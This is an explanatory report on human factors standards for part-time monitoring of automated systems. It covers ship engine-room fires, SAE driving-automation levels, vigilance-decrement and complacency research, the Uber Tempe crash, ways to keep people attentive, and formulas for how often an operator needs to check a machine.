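# Human factors standards for part-time monitoring of safety-critical automation

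## What is part-time monitoring?

Part-time monitoring is the supervision of an automated function only at intervals, only in response to alerts, or while doing other work. People monitor this way when a machine can run without constant attention but still needs some human supervision. Examples include ships' engines at night, cars that steer themselves on a motorway, chemical plants, autopilots, and more recently AI systems whose decisions a person can overrule. Designers and regulators often count the person monitoring as a safeguard. Specialists in human factors, the study of how people perform within technical systems, examine whether that safeguard is effective, and standards bodies turn their findings into requirements.

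The Maritime and Port Authority of Singapore's *Engine Room Fire*, an accident summary for ship operators, describes a fire on a container ship off the African coast, where the crew monitored the engine room part-time. The engine room was empty, as it normally was at night, and its alarms were set to sound in the common areas and the duty engineer's cabin. The second engineer made his usual patrol at 10 p.m. and went to bed. Three hours later an alarm woke him, and the fire alarm sounded before he had left his cabin. He found smoke near one of the auxiliary engines, shut that engine down, then realised the fire was already too big for extinguishers. The crew stopped the main engine and released carbon dioxide into the space, but 32 of the 165 gas bottles did not discharge. The ship drifted until a salvage tug arrived.

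Fuel had leaked onto a hot exhaust manifold from a line whose securing bracket was missing. The gas bottles failed because their activating heads had corroded and seized. According to the ship's records, the engineers had inspected the gas system monthly, quarterly and yearly. Such corrosion takes time, so either nobody noticed it or, as the authority suggests, the crew may have thought it could wait until the next servicing.

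### Four forms of the duty

Part-time duties differ in what brings the person's attention to the machine.

- *Checks at intervals.* The person looks on a schedule, and between looks nobody watches. A ship's officer, for example, must test the autopilot by hand at least once a watch. That rule comes from the STCW Code, the international code on the training, certification and watchkeeping of seafarers, which the Australian Maritime Safety Authority's *Watchkeeping Standards* (2013) reprints in part.
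- *Standby for an alert.* The person does something else, or sleeps, until the system calls. The engineer in his cabin was on standby.
- *Attention shared among several systems.* The person is at work the whole time, but each system gets a fraction of it. An operator in the control room of a process plant may answer for a large number of control loops, each of which holds one temperature, pressure or flow at its set value. Someone who supervises several AI agents at once is in the same position.
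- *A watch that is continuous on paper but intermittent in practice.* The rule demands unbroken attention, and the job makes that impossible. A ship's lookout is often in this position.

The code requires the lookout to maintain "a continuous state of vigilance" and forbids any other duty that could interfere with the task. But in daylight it allows the officer in charge of the bridge to be the only lookout, provided that conditions are safe and help is close at hand. The same officer must regularly check the steering, the compasses, the lights, the radio and the alarm panel of an unattended engine room, and cannot do all this while watching the sea continuously. An assessor who takes the wording literally will therefore give credit for continuous monitoring that does not happen.

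*Adoption Of The Seafarers' Training, Certification And Watchkeeping Code* includes the duty engineer of a periodically unmanned engine room in its definition of "operational level". The definition also requires "maintaining direct control" over every function in the engineer's area, which an on-call engineer who is asleep cannot do. The convention's rule on watch arrangements, which *STCW Chapter VIII Watch keeping* reproduces, describes on-call work more accurately. It requires engineering officers to be "immediately available and on call", whereas navigating officers must be physically on the bridge or in a room directly associated with it.

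### Level 2 and Level 3

Carmakers make a similar distinction using the six levels of driving automation, numbered 0 to 5, in standard J3016 from SAE International, an engineering society that writes vehicle standards. At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout and step in without being prompted. At Level 3 the car does all of the driving within set conditions, such as a motorway in good weather. The driver may look away but must respond when the car issues a request to take over. Engineers call it a takeover when the driver resumes control.

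Level 3 drivers stand by for an alert, while Level 2 drivers are supposed to watch continuously, though in practice their watch easily becomes intermittent. The Level 2 driver has to detect problems, such as the car misreading a lane marking. At Level 3, the car has to detect its own limits early enough to request the driver's help, and if it fails, there may be nobody watching the road. Level 3 drivers still have to respond to evident failures elsewhere in the vehicle, even without a request.

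J3016 classifies systems by how the designer has divided the work between car and driver. The higher number does not mean the driver's job is easier or safer, and J3016 contains no evidence that drivers can do their share.

### What automation leaves to people

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of why such duties go wrong. It deals mainly with process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. Bainbridge starts with a designer who considers the operator unreliable and so automates as much as possible. The designer's own errors then become a major source of operating trouble, and the operator is left with whatever the designer could not work out how to automate, which may be an arbitrary collection of tasks. Most of the remaining work is watching the automation and taking over when it fails.

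Taking over requires skills that watching does not maintain. An experienced process operator can move a plant to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, while a novice makes the output oscillate around the target. Timing and fine adjustment fade without use, so a veteran who has spent years watching a screen may control the plant like a novice. Knowledge fades too, because people best recall what they use often. The operator also lacks a current picture of the process. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants might arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, but an operator called in by an alarm doesn't have that time. Takeovers also tend to happen when something is already wrong and the job demands more skill than usual.

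Watching is also hard, because people cannot keep up effective visual attention for long when almost nothing happens (the vigilance decrement). An automatic alarm therefore has to do the basic watching, but someone still has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators keep a log does not ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Good automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it until it no longer can, which is why Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously".

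Her hardest point is that the person monitoring the computer has "an impossible task". The owner installed the computer because it decides faster than a person and uses more information, so the person cannot verify its decisions as they happen and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If the computer was installed because human judgement is inadequate for the task, the person has no sound basis even for that.

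The paper makes an argument supported by earlier studies and reports no new experiment. It does not show how often or how badly monitoring fails. ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, has nevertheless adopted its main claim, describing monitoring as something people are "not particularly good at doing". Critics usually object to the pessimism one might draw from that claim. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), a rereading of Bainbridge, criticizes specialists who treat variation in human performance as a liability to eliminate or control. It argues that the variation is an asset and that few of the field's own remedies would work without it. The two positions are compatible, because people can be poor at waiting for a rare fault and good at improvising once they understand it. A part-time duty usually requires both waiting and improvising.

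### Hits, misses and base rates

Judging a monitor, human or electronic, requires four terms. A hit is a reaction to a real fault, a miss is a failure to react to one, and a false alarm is a reaction when nothing is wrong. The base rate is how often a fault is present. The table uses invented figures for 10,000 checks of a machine that is faulty in 10 of them. The monitor catches nine in ten faults and gives a false alarm in one in a hundred of the checks where nothing is wrong.

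| | Fault present (10 checks) | No fault (9,990 checks) |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor reacts | 9 hits | about 100 false alarms |
| Monitor does not react | 1 miss | about 9,890 correct silences |

Only about one in twelve of this monitor's reactions concerns a real fault, even though the monitor sounds good. If the same monitor watched a machine that was faulty in one check out of ten, ten in eleven of its reactions would be right. The difference is due entirely to the base rate of faults. Safety-critical automation seldom fails, so its monitors nearly always work with a low base rate, as in the table.

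An alarm's threshold also involves a trade-off, because raising it reduces false alarms but increases misses. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Marine transportation safety investigation report M18P0014* describes an extreme case on the container ship *MOL Prestige*, where a fire in January 2018 seriously injured five of the crew. The high-temperature alarm on a fuel tank had been set 30 °C above the safe maximum, so it would miss any dangerous temperature within that range, however alert the crew were. The ship could leave its engine room unattended, although engineers were working there that evening.

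### Turning "shall monitor" into a requirement

Several kinds of rule govern these duties, and writers often mix them up. A technical standard is a document in which a body of experts sets out requirements, definitions or test methods. Compliance is voluntary until a law or contract makes it compulsory. A regulation, in the broad sense, is binding law. Under type approval, an authority examines a sample of a product and approves the design, and the maker may then sell matching copies. Cars reach the market this way in Europe and many other countries. Certification is a formal statement that a product, person or organisation meets stated requirements.

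One night in an unattended engine room can involve most of these. The European Union's *Directive 2009/45/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2009), which member states had to carry into national law, required passenger ships on domestic voyages to have documents showing they were fit to run with the engine room unattended. In Britain, the government may authorise classification societies, which are private bodies that survey ships, to give certain approvals on its behalf, as the Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *MGN 670* explains. The engineer also needs a certificate. The agency's *MIN 654 Engineering and Electro technical Officer Oral Exam Syllabus* (2026) covers duty engineers for periodically unmanned engine rooms, and examiners ask candidates about routine and emergency scenarios. An oral exam can show that an engineer knows what to do about a fuel leak, but not that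 an engineer who is asleep at one in the morning will reach it in time.

That gap is hard to close while the underlying rule is "the operator shall monitor the system". An assessor can do little with this rule because it doesn't specify any observation that would count as a failure. ISO/IEC 17007, guidance from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2026) on writing documents used to assess conformity, separates the requirements an object must meet, the methods for checking them (such as test methods), and the rules of the wider assessment scheme. "Shall monitor" is at best part of a requirement, and the rule includes no method for checking whether the operator has met it.

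The STCW Code requires officers to check course, position and speed "at sufficiently frequent intervals", which is hard to audit because inspectors could disagree about what is sufficient. Its requirement to test the autopilot at least once a watch is easy to audit. But a rule can be auditable without ensuring effective monitoring. Testing once a watch may be far too seldom to catch a failing autopilot in time, and an operator can comply with a logging rule by copying down numbers without noticing them.

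A useful requirement has to describe performance, so that an assessor can fail a ship that doesn't meet it. For a ship's engineer on call, it might state that in unannounced trials, including some in the small hours, the engineer reaches the controls within a given number of minutes of the alarm and chooses the right action in a given share of trials. The time limit and the success rate would have to be based on the hazard.

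### Three conditions

Any requirement for part-time monitoring has to establish that the person notices a problem, has time to respond, and can act effectively, because monitoring fails if any of these is missing.

An alarm woke the engineer on the container ship, but the hazard window had almost closed by the time he reached the engine. The hazard window is the time between the first detectable sign of a failure and the point at which nobody can prevent the harm. Johnsen and Park (2025), in *Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight*, observe that in a crisis it can take ten minutes to see what is happening, understand it and act correctly. Many failures leave far less time than that. The ten-minute figure comes from a review of accidents, expert interviews and case studies, so it is better read as a warning than as a measured average.

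Acting effectively depends on equipment and authority as much as on skill. ICAO holds that people who remain responsible for a task must have the authority to carry it out, adequate information, and controls that let them intervene. On the burning ship, the officers decided to flood the engine room with gas, but a fifth of the bottles did not open.

Small failure rates in each condition also combine into a larger one. Suppose a person notices nine faults in ten, has enough time in nine out of ten of those cases, and acts correctly in nine out of ten of the rest. The duty then succeeds about 73 times in 100, which is a weak safeguard against a serious hazard. Bainbridge concluded that failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs, and that the plant should not be built if no such response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

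## How well do people watch automation that rarely fails?

People watch fairly well for the first few minutes and worse after that. They do especially badly when the automation has worked reliably so far and they have something else to do, which is the usual situation in part-time monitoring. During the Second World War, British airmen watching radar screens for German submarines on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay missed more blips the longer they watched, though they were well trained and had every reason to try hard. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from the US National Academies, recounts how the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem and how his experiments founded research on vigilance. Researchers have since found much the same decline in many other tasks.

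### Mackworth's clock

Mackworth's volunteers watched a plain dial whose pointer jumped forward about once a second. Occasionally it jumped twice as far, and they had to report each double jump. Just over half a percent of the jumps were double, according to PsyToolkit, a collection of psychology experiments that includes a version of the test. Detection fell by about 10 percent in the first half hour, then declined more slowly for the rest of the two-hour watch.

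*The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, compares curves from three laboratories that used about 30 signals an hour. In one, people caught about 85% of the signals at first and about 75% by the end. In the other two, they caught roughly 70% at first and only slightly more than half by the end, after 80 minutes in one and two hours in the other. Mackworth also found that a half-hour break, a telephone call in the middle of the watch, or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline. Urging people to pay special attention had no effect, which suggests that a rule merely telling operators to be vigilant is unlikely to help.

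*Vigilance and Target Detection* reports, from a 1974 analysis of many experiments, that in most tasks the decline in detection is complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it happens in the first 15. In very demanding tasks it can start in the first few minutes. Sometimes people slow down instead of missing things. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, tested 52 people on a simulated radar display with 16 aircraft symbols, ten of which changed in each half hour. Over two hours, both men and women took longer and longer to notice the changes.

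### Seeing less, or reporting less?

A watcher's hit rate can fall because the watcher has become worse at telling signals from non-signals, or less willing to report doubtful ones. Signal detection theory, a statistical account of such decisions, separates these two causes by using false alarms as well as hits. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between signals and non-signals on the watcher's internal scale, in standard deviations. It is calculated as d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the hit rate, F is the false-alarm rate, and z converts a proportion into the corresponding point on a normal curve. The criterion is the level of evidence at which the watcher decides to report a signal.

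Suppose a watcher starts with 85% hits and 5% false alarms, which gives a d′ of about 2.7. An hour later, the hit rate has fallen to 75%. If false alarms have also fallen, to about 2%, d′ is unchanged and the watcher has become more cautious. If false alarms are still at 5%, d′ has fallen to 2.3 and the watcher has become worse at telling signals from non-signals.

In 1979 the psychologist Raja Parasuraman asked which tasks cause a true loss of sensitivity. He sorted existing studies by type of task and saw a pattern, which he tested in an experiment that *The vigilance decrement* describes. Listeners heard either 15 or 30 sounds a minute for three 15-minute blocks. Some had to detect a tone inside a burst of noise, which they could do from the sound alone. Others heard a tone every time and had to notice when it was slightly louder than usual, so they had to remember the usual loudness.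 Hits and false alarms fell in all four groups, so everyone became more reluctant to respond. Sensitivity fell only in the group that compared tones from memory at the faster rate.

An engineer who must notice that a temperature is higher than usual has to compare it with a remembered value. Marking the normal range on the gauge removes the need to remember, which may make the task somewhat easier.

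Later work complicated this pattern. A 1995 analysis by See and colleagues covered 138 experimental conditions and found some loss of sensitivity in most of them, including many outside Parasuraman's danger zone. Thomson and colleagues objected in 2016 that many modern tasks are so easy that people give almost no false alarms even at the start. When people grow more cautious, their false alarms can hardly fall, so only their hits drop, which looks like a loss of sensitivity. To test this, they had people watch a stream of words for four-legged animals, and some people's streams also included other animals as lures. When they compared only the responses to targets and lures, people had become more cautious but no less sensitive. Critics replied that Thomson's group had ignored large parts of the older literature.

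Another possibility is that the person sometimes stops paying attention altogether. During these lapses they give neither hits nor false alarms, which, averaged over a watch, can look like both caution and lost sensitivity. McCarley and Yamani modelled lapses separately in 2021 and found evidence of growing caution, falling sensitivity and more lapses. When other researchers applied the method to a large earlier dataset, lapses accounted for the apparent loss of sensitivity. The growing caution is therefore well established, but the loss of sensitivity is still disputed, and lapses probably explain part of what earlier researchers took for it. The difference matters to designers because a clearer display helps someone who has trouble seeing the signal, but not someone who isn't paying attention.

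The pace of events also affects whether people miss signals or respond to them late. *Missed signals and the vigilance decrement*, a dissertation, compared fast and slow streams of events. People with the fast stream missed more and more signals but answered the ones they caught as quickly as before. People with the slow stream kept catching most signals but took longer to respond. Slow streams are closer to what a plant operator sees, so operators may respond late, which is harmless only if the hazard window is long.

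### Depleted or disengaged?

Psychologists disagree about why the decline happens, and the explanation affects what a designer should do. Under the resource account, watching uses up a limited supply of attention faster than it recovers. Consistent with this, people rate vigilance tasks as demanding and stressful. Under the disengagement account, too little happens to hold people's attention, so their arousal drops or their minds wander to something more interesting.

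Both accounts predict that a break will help, one because the supply recovers and the other because the monotony stops. The length of break needed is better evidence for choosing between them. In 1958 Jenkins interrupted a watch for 30 seconds every five minutes, which markedly reduced both missed signals and slowing. Half a minute seems very little time for a depleted resource to recover. Sharpe and Tyndall, in *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, also say that resource theory poorly explains quick recovery after short breaks.

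If watchers' performance declines because they are overloaded, a second task should speed up the decline, but if it declines because they are bored, a second task should slow it down. Mishler and Chen, in *Boring but Demanding*, tested this with 117 people who watched a 45-minute video of a drive in a partly automated car. An oncoming car appeared about every two seconds, 1,350 in all, and viewers had to press a key for each of the 68 that crossed the centre line. One group did only this. A second group also heard eight simple general-knowledge questions during the drive, such as whether January is the first month of the year. A third group instead heard eight questions about the road, such as whether the speed limit was 55, and had to look around for the answer.

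Across all groups, the hit rate fell from 98.7% in the first quarter of the hazards to 93.8% in the last, which means that misses rose from about 1 in 76 to 1 in 16. The group with general-knowledge questions caught 98.0% overall, against 94.5% in each of the other two. A resource account alone cannot easily explain why this extra work helped, and a boredom account alone cannot easily explain why the road questions, which should have been at least as engaging, did not. Mishler and Chen suggest that both processes operate, and that the road questions made people more alert but also competed for their visual attention. This explanation fits the data, but they proposed it after seeing the results and would need another experiment to confirm it.

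People also adjust to how often signals appear. Hazards came at three a minute in the practice session and 1.7 a minute in the real one, so some of the growing caution may have been a sensible correction. Mishler and Chen accept this but point out that it can't explain why the groups differed. Craig made a similar argument about the whole field in the 1970s. He reviewed 30 studies and concluded that volunteers start out expecting too many signals, then adjust how often they respond to match what they see. With automation that almost never fails, this adjustment moves their response rate close to zero.

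### Complacency and rare targets

Apart from the effects of time on watch, people also check a machine less because it has been working. They show automation complacency if they check less than the actual risk of failure warrants. An assessor therefore needs to know how much checking would have been optimal before calling someone complacent.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published the classic experiment in 1993. Their volunteers flew a simple flight simulation on a personal computer, steering and managing fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored the engine gauges and dealt with faults. The volunteers were supposed to catch any faults the routine missed. For some people the routine's reliability stayed the same throughout, and for others it switched between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with constant reliability were catching substantially fewer of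 the missed faults than people with changing reliability. In a second experiment, volunteers who only had to watch the gauges caught nearly all the missed faults, whether or not the reliability changed.

The second result matters more for part-time duties. These people could watch the gauges, but they neglected them when other work competed for their attention and the automation gave them no reason to look. Part-time monitors usually have other work, and engineers aim for constant, high reliability, so good engineering recreates the condition in which people monitored worse. Half an hour in a laboratory probably understates the effect, because a driver or a ship's engineer may go months without seeing a failure.

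People are also more likely to miss rare faults when they do look for them. In a 2005 study by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, people searching simulated baggage X-rays missed 7% of targets when half the bags contained one, but 30% when only one bag in a hundred did, although the images were no harder. People who seldom find anything stop searching sooner and want more evidence before they report a target. Baddeley and Colquhoun found a similar effect in 1969 in a vigilance task where the share of targets varied between 2% and 36%. People caught a higher proportion of the targets when they were more common, but also gave more false alarms.

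A human monitor's hit rate drops as the machine improves, so it is risky to measure the rate in a simulator full of faults and then use it in a safety assessment of a machine that fails once a year. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that hit rates also drop when people can't predict when or where a signal will appear. People do better when signals come at regular intervals, and when signals could appear anywhere, people favour the parts of the display where they have seen the most signals.

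### On the road

A Level 2 driver has all these problems at once. In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), Greenlee and colleagues had people watch for hazards for 40 minutes in a simulated automated car. Detection fell steeply, reactions slowed, and people described the drive as demanding and distressing. In a follow-up the next year, the group made the hazards' positions less predictable and the traffic denser. People did worse, which suggests that overload plays a part in driving too.

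People supervising automation on real roads sometimes stop watching altogether, whereas volunteers in a simulator at least keep their eyes on the screen. In 2012 and 2013 Google gave an early motorway driving system to employees who had not worked on its self-driving project. They had two hours of training and knew that the system was experimental, that it needed their constant supervision, and that cameras were filming them. *Waymo's Fatigue Risk Management Framework*, by Favaro, Hutchings and colleagues at the company that grew out of the project, reports that some people used their phones or took their hands off the wheel for long periods. Some slept at the wheel, a few of them for a long time. Every participant was clearly inattentive at some point.

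The company found incautious behaviour in 11% of sessions shorter than 15 minutes and 66% of sessions longer than 30. Part of that gap exists because a longer drive gives people more time to pick up a phone. But if the risk per minute stayed the same, the long sessions would have to last about nine times as long as the short ones to produce those figures. Some drives may have been that long, but it seems more likely that people got more careless as a drive went on. The pattern was visible within two weeks.

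Waymo cites the trial as one reason it gave up on systems that need a driver's supervision. It has a commercial interest in that conclusion because it sells rides in cars without drivers. The footage is still hard to dismiss, because company staff under observation are about as favourable a group as one could pick, and the system they used was far less capable than later ones.

The same weakness contributed to a death on the night of 18 March 2018, when one of Uber's automated test cars hit Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her and did not predict that she would cross the car's path. The operator, alone in the car, was looking down at a phone streaming a television show and looked up about a second before the crash. The National Transportation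 Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the United States, named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for overseeing its operators poorly and for not adequately addressing automation complacency. Uber had stopped putting a second person in each car some months earlier, and it seldom reviewed video of its operators, although it was able to.

The Tempe operator had stopped watching, whereas people in Mackworth's experiment tried to watch and got worse at it, so Tempe is not an example of the vigilance decrement. Favaro and colleagues make a similar distinction between deliberate and involuntary inattention, and note that the two need different remedies. Rest breaks help someone who is getting tired, but do less for a person who has learned over many uneventful nights that nothing happens when they look away. The two kinds of inattention also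 overlap, because drowsy drivers often reach for a distraction to keep themselves awake.

### What helps

*Vigilance Decrement Measurement, Prediction, and Intervention Design in Safety-Critical Environments*, a 2026 dissertation from the University of Washington, reviewed 52 studies and found 18 strategies for keeping people vigilant. It rates sleep and breaks, ingested substances, mindfulness, and changes to the task as the most sustainable in real workplaces. This rating reflects whether an employer could keep using a strategy and doesn't measure how many faults people catch with it.

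*How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation* (Cabrall, Eriksson and colleagues, 2019) surveys influential research on automation in several industries and sorts the recommendations from that research into six areas.

| Approach | Example | Studies recommending it |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid the supervising role | Skip the levels of automation that need a human supervisor | Under about 5% |
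| Reduce it in fact | Return control to the person at intervals | Around 50% |
| Change how it feels | Share the steering, or make the automation seem less capable | Under about 20% |
| Train, select or reward people | Practice, or points for good supervision | Around 50% |
| Support the person's thinking | Show what the automation is doing and where its limits are | Around 70% or more |
| Use the surroundings | Tie information to the traffic and the task at hand | Around 70% or more |

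The last column measures popularity among researchers. People who study how to supervise automation are unlikely to recommend eliminating the job, so the low figure in the first row is weak evidence of whether eliminating it would work. Waymo chose to eliminate it. Cabrall and colleagues also looked at seven Level 2 systems on sale around 2017 and found that their makers relied mostly on instructions in the manual and on warnings given after the driver had stopped paying attention.

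Breaks have been studied the longest, from Mackworth's half hour to Jenkins's 30 seconds. McCormack found in 1958 that a longer interruption restored reaction times more than a shorter one. But the machine keeps running during a break, so either a colleague takes over or the system has to be safe with nobody watching. Rotation solves this by swapping people between watching and other work. European aviation security rules normally limit baggage screeners to 20 minutes of continuous image review, followed by at least ten minutes away from it. This is consistent with the finding that most of the decline comes in the first half hour. Rotation works here because an airport, unlike a lorry or a small ship, has several people on duty who can take turns. After each swap, the new person also has to find out what has been happening.

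**Secondary tasks.** Other studies have had results similar to Mishler and Chen's with general-knowledge questions. Truck drivers in a simulator drove better when they had a brief voice conversation every 15 minutes. Air traffic monitors maintained their performance when they had to click on each aircraft as it entered their airspace. The tasks that help tend to be short and occasional, and they leave the eyes free or direct them to where the operator should be looking anyway. Continuous tasks that load the memory make the decline in performance worse, and a review of ordinary driving linked phone use to more collisions and missed hazards. Advice to give the driver something to do is therefore of little use unless it specifies the kind of task. Waymo includes what it calls supplemental engagement among 20 measures for its test operators, along with continued education, fatigue reporting,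 real-time alertness checks and schedules that adapt to the operator. The number of measures suggests that the company expects little from any one of them.

**Periodic manual control.** Handing the task back now and then keeps the person involved and may also slow the loss of skill that worried Bainbridge. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy reported in 1996 that people who had a spell of manual control monitored the automation better afterward than people who had full automation throughout. Scallen and colleagues switched control every 15, 30 or 60 seconds and found that people performed better with the shorter cycles but had to work harder and neglected other tasks. Endsley and Kiris found that people responded more slowly right after an automation failure than they did in steady manual control, so each handover brings a period of slower responses. Scheduled handovers seem to help. In a driving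 simulator, Merat and colleagues found that drivers controlled the car better when it handed over at fixed intervals than when it did so because they had looked away for too long.

Adaptive automation changes the amount of automation in real time, for example when the operator is overloaded or performing badly. O'Hara and Higgins (2020) reviewed the research for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in *Adaptive Automation*. They found that adaptive automation generally improved performance and operators' understanding of the automation. It also helped people recognise and recover from automation failures, which is what matters most to a safety assessor, but the research on that is limited. They found few guidelines for designing or reviewing such systems, so a regulator would have little basis for judging an application for one.

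If people miss faults because faults are rare, one remedy is to add harmless test events. Airports do this with threat image projection, in which software inserts a picture of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray of a real bag and then tells the screener whether they caught it. Screeners see more targets and get the kind of feedback that helped Mackworth's volunteers. The tests also produce a hit rate for each screener, so an employer can learn that someone is missing targets before a real bomb comes through.

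Some older laboratory work supports the principle. In several studies in *Vigilance and Target Detection*, people trained with frequent signals later did better than those trained with infrequent ones, even when signals became rare. But greater willingness to respond also produces more false alarms, and the measured hit rate applies to the inserted pictures, which may be easier to spot than a carefully hidden weapon. Seeding is also easier in baggage screening because the software can remove the fake. A false reading on a ship's alarm panel could lead an engineer to shut down a healthy engine, or hide a real fault that occurs at the same moment. Fake hazards on a real road would be worse. Seeding suits duties in which the person reviews images, records or decisions and there is time to cancel a mistaken response.

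### Can training remove the limit?

Sharpe and Tyndall argued in 2025 that no one can sustain perfect attention, whatever their training or motivation. They cite evidence that attention rises and falls several times a second, that the brain networks behind it fluctuate, and that lapses grow more frequent with time on task, even in people who have slept. They argue that apparent exceptions, including elite soldiers who stay vigilant for unusually long periods, experienced meditators, and people who take the stimulant modafinil, manage a limited capacity better but still show lapses when measured closely.

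Sharpe and Tyndall are probably right that people will always miss some faults, but safety assessors need to know whether a trained person misses one in five or one in five hundred. The exceptions matter more than Sharpe and Tyndall allow, because a method that halves the misses is valuable even if some remain. A 1981 experiment by Fisk and Schneider suggests that training might help. They gave people several hundred practice trials until detection became automatic, and performance then held steady throughout the watch. But such training needs a signal that always looks the same, and automation tends to fail in ways nobody has practised.

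A year later, Sharpe took a more careful position. In *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously*, Sharpe, Horne and Blacker (2026) call it an open question whether attention has a hard ceiling. They accept that laboratory findings don't always carry over to real work, where experienced operators can use their knowledge of the situation and their procedures to compensate. They still think the problem is serious, and cite a review of occupational studies that found that performance declined within 5 to 15 minutes in military, medical, nuclear, air traffic and lifeguarding tasks. Among lifeguards, experience reduced but did not eliminate the decline.

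The effect size they report, partial eta squared, leaves out stable differences between people when a study tests the same people repeatedly. It can therefore be large even when those differences are bigger than the effect of time. Their values, often above 0.70, don't show that time on task accounts for most of the variation in performance, as they conclude. In Mishler and Chen's experiment, partial eta squared for hit rate was only 0.13.

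Laboratory studies could underestimate or overestimate how well real operators monitor automation. A volunteer pressing a key for course credit has less at stake than a ship's officer, no colleagues to talk to and no idea what should happen next, so real operators may do better. But Mackworth's volunteers saw a signal every few minutes, and Mishler and Chen's saw more than one a minute. A real operator may wait a year for one, and research on rare targets and complacency suggests that this makes monitoring worse. Copying a percentage from a laboratory study into a safety case would be reckless. The direction of the effects is better supported, since it also appeared outside the laboratory, among Google employees in a car.

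### Short watches

Part-time monitoring has an advantage over the tasks in most of these experiments because the watch can be short. If half the decline comes within 15 minutes, a person who watches for five minutes and then does something else should avoid most of it. The experiments with breaks also suggest this, as does Waymo's 11% against 66%. Sharpe and colleagues complain that the field has no agreed maximum for continuous monitoring based on this research. For a demanding visual search, 10 to 20 minutes would be a defensible starting limit, to be shortened where tests of the actual job show an earlier decline, as with lifeguards.

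Short watches don't solve every monitoring problem. The rare-target effect can occur before boredom sets in, because people who expect to find nothing search badly from the start. Complacency may even be worse in people who check the display briefly and repeatedly find it normal. They also haven't seen the process's recent history, so they can easily miss a slow drift unless the display shows a trend.

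Most research on breaks concerns pauses within one long watch. It doesn't measure how well an engineer performs a two-minute inspection every four hours, week after week, on a machine that is always fine. The gas system on the container ship is a discouraging example, because it failed despite regular inspections. Even if the person is fresh at each look, a ten-minute watch every hour leaves the machine unwatched for the other fifty minutes.

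## How often must an operator look, and how many systems can one person cover?

The risk from those fifty unwatched minutes depends on how quickly a failure becomes harmful. If a bearing overheats over two days, the next inspection will find it, but a fuel leak near a hot exhaust may start a fire long before then. A standard therefore has to base the time between checks on how long a failure takes to cause harm.

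### What regular checks catch

Suppose a person looks at a machine every T minutes. A fault shows its first detectable sign at some moment unrelated to the schedule, and the hazard window, W, starts to run. The person needs R minutes to respond after noticing the fault, so a look helps only if it comes within the first W − R minutes. The wait until the next look is equally likely to be anything from zero to T. If T is at least W − R, the chance that the look comes early enough is (W − R)/T. The person must also recognise the fault on looking, which happens with probability p. So:

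share of failures caught = p(W − R)/T

Suppose the hazard window is 10 minutes, the response takes 2 minutes, checks occur every 30 minutes and each look has a 90% chance of revealing the fault. An operator who never skips a check would then catch 0.9 × (10 − 2)/30, or 24%, of failures in time. Perfect detection would raise this share only to 27%. A slower response would lower it sharply, to 12% if the operator needs six minutes and to zero if the operator needs ten.

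Shorter intervals help a great deal at first, as this table for the same machine shows.

| Check interval | Looks per hour | Caught, if each look is a fresh chance | Caught, if a person who misses a fault once always misses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 min | 2 | 24% | 24% |
| 15 min | 4 | 48% | 48% |
| 10 min | 6 | 72% | 72% |
| 8 min | 7.5 | 90% | 90% |
| 5 min | 12 | 95% | 90% |
| 4 min | 15 | 99% | 90% |

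Halving the interval between looks doubles the share of faults that get a timely look, until the interval reaches W − R, which is eight minutes here. At that interval or shorter, every fault gets at least one timely look, so looking more often helps only by giving the operator another chance to catch a fault missed on an earlier look.

A second look is worth less if it isn't independent of the first, and looks by one person usually aren't independent. Someone who believes that a high reading is normal for this engine will probably still believe it five minutes later. Both looks also rely on the same sensor, and a person who has just seen a healthy machine expects to see one again. A 1983 US Nuclear Regulatory Commission handbook on human error gives a rough correction. For closely related actions, it puts the chance of a second error halfway between the independent value and certainty, which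 here means 55% instead of 10%. Two looks then catch about 94.5% of faults instead of 99%. A growing fault may be easier to see the second time, which would raise the catch rate. Still, a second person or a separate instrument may add more than a second look by the same person at the same gauge.

The formula also assumes evenly spaced looks. If the looks come at random moments and average one every eight minutes, the share of failures caught falls from 90% to 59%, because operators miss failures during the long gaps and the extra looks in the short gaps don't make up for it. A rule about check intervals should limit the longest gap, because an auditor who calculates only the average could pass an operator who misses 41% of failures.

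### What a look is worth

Looking also takes time away from other work, so looking more often is not always better. In 1970, the engineer Thomas Sheridan treated this as a trade-off between the gains and losses from looking. *How often supervisor should sample* gives a procedure for calculating how long a supervisor should wait between looks to get the greatest net gain, if the supervisor resets the controls after each look using the best information available. It uses a Bayesian method to value information before anyone has collected it. For each possible reading, the supervisor works out how much better the resulting action would be than carrying on without looking, then averages these gains, weighted by each reading's probability. A look is worthwhile when this average gain exceeds the loss from taking it.

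A simplified version fits the machine above. Suppose it fails once in 1,000 hours and each uncaught failure costs $1 million. Each look covers eight minutes of possible failures and reveals 90% of them, so it has about a 0.012% chance of preventing a loss and is worth about $120. Each look is worth the same at any interval of eight minutes or more, because the looks cover separate stretches of time. If a look costs less than $120, the person should look at least every eight minutes. If it costs more, the person should not rely on looks at all. A longer interval, such as half an hour, is therefore never the best choice in this simple case.

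In practice, each check disrupts other work more as checks become more frequent, and one inspection may cover dozens of possible faults with different hazard windows. A round every half hour can be right for slow faults, as long as it isn't counted as protection against fast ones.

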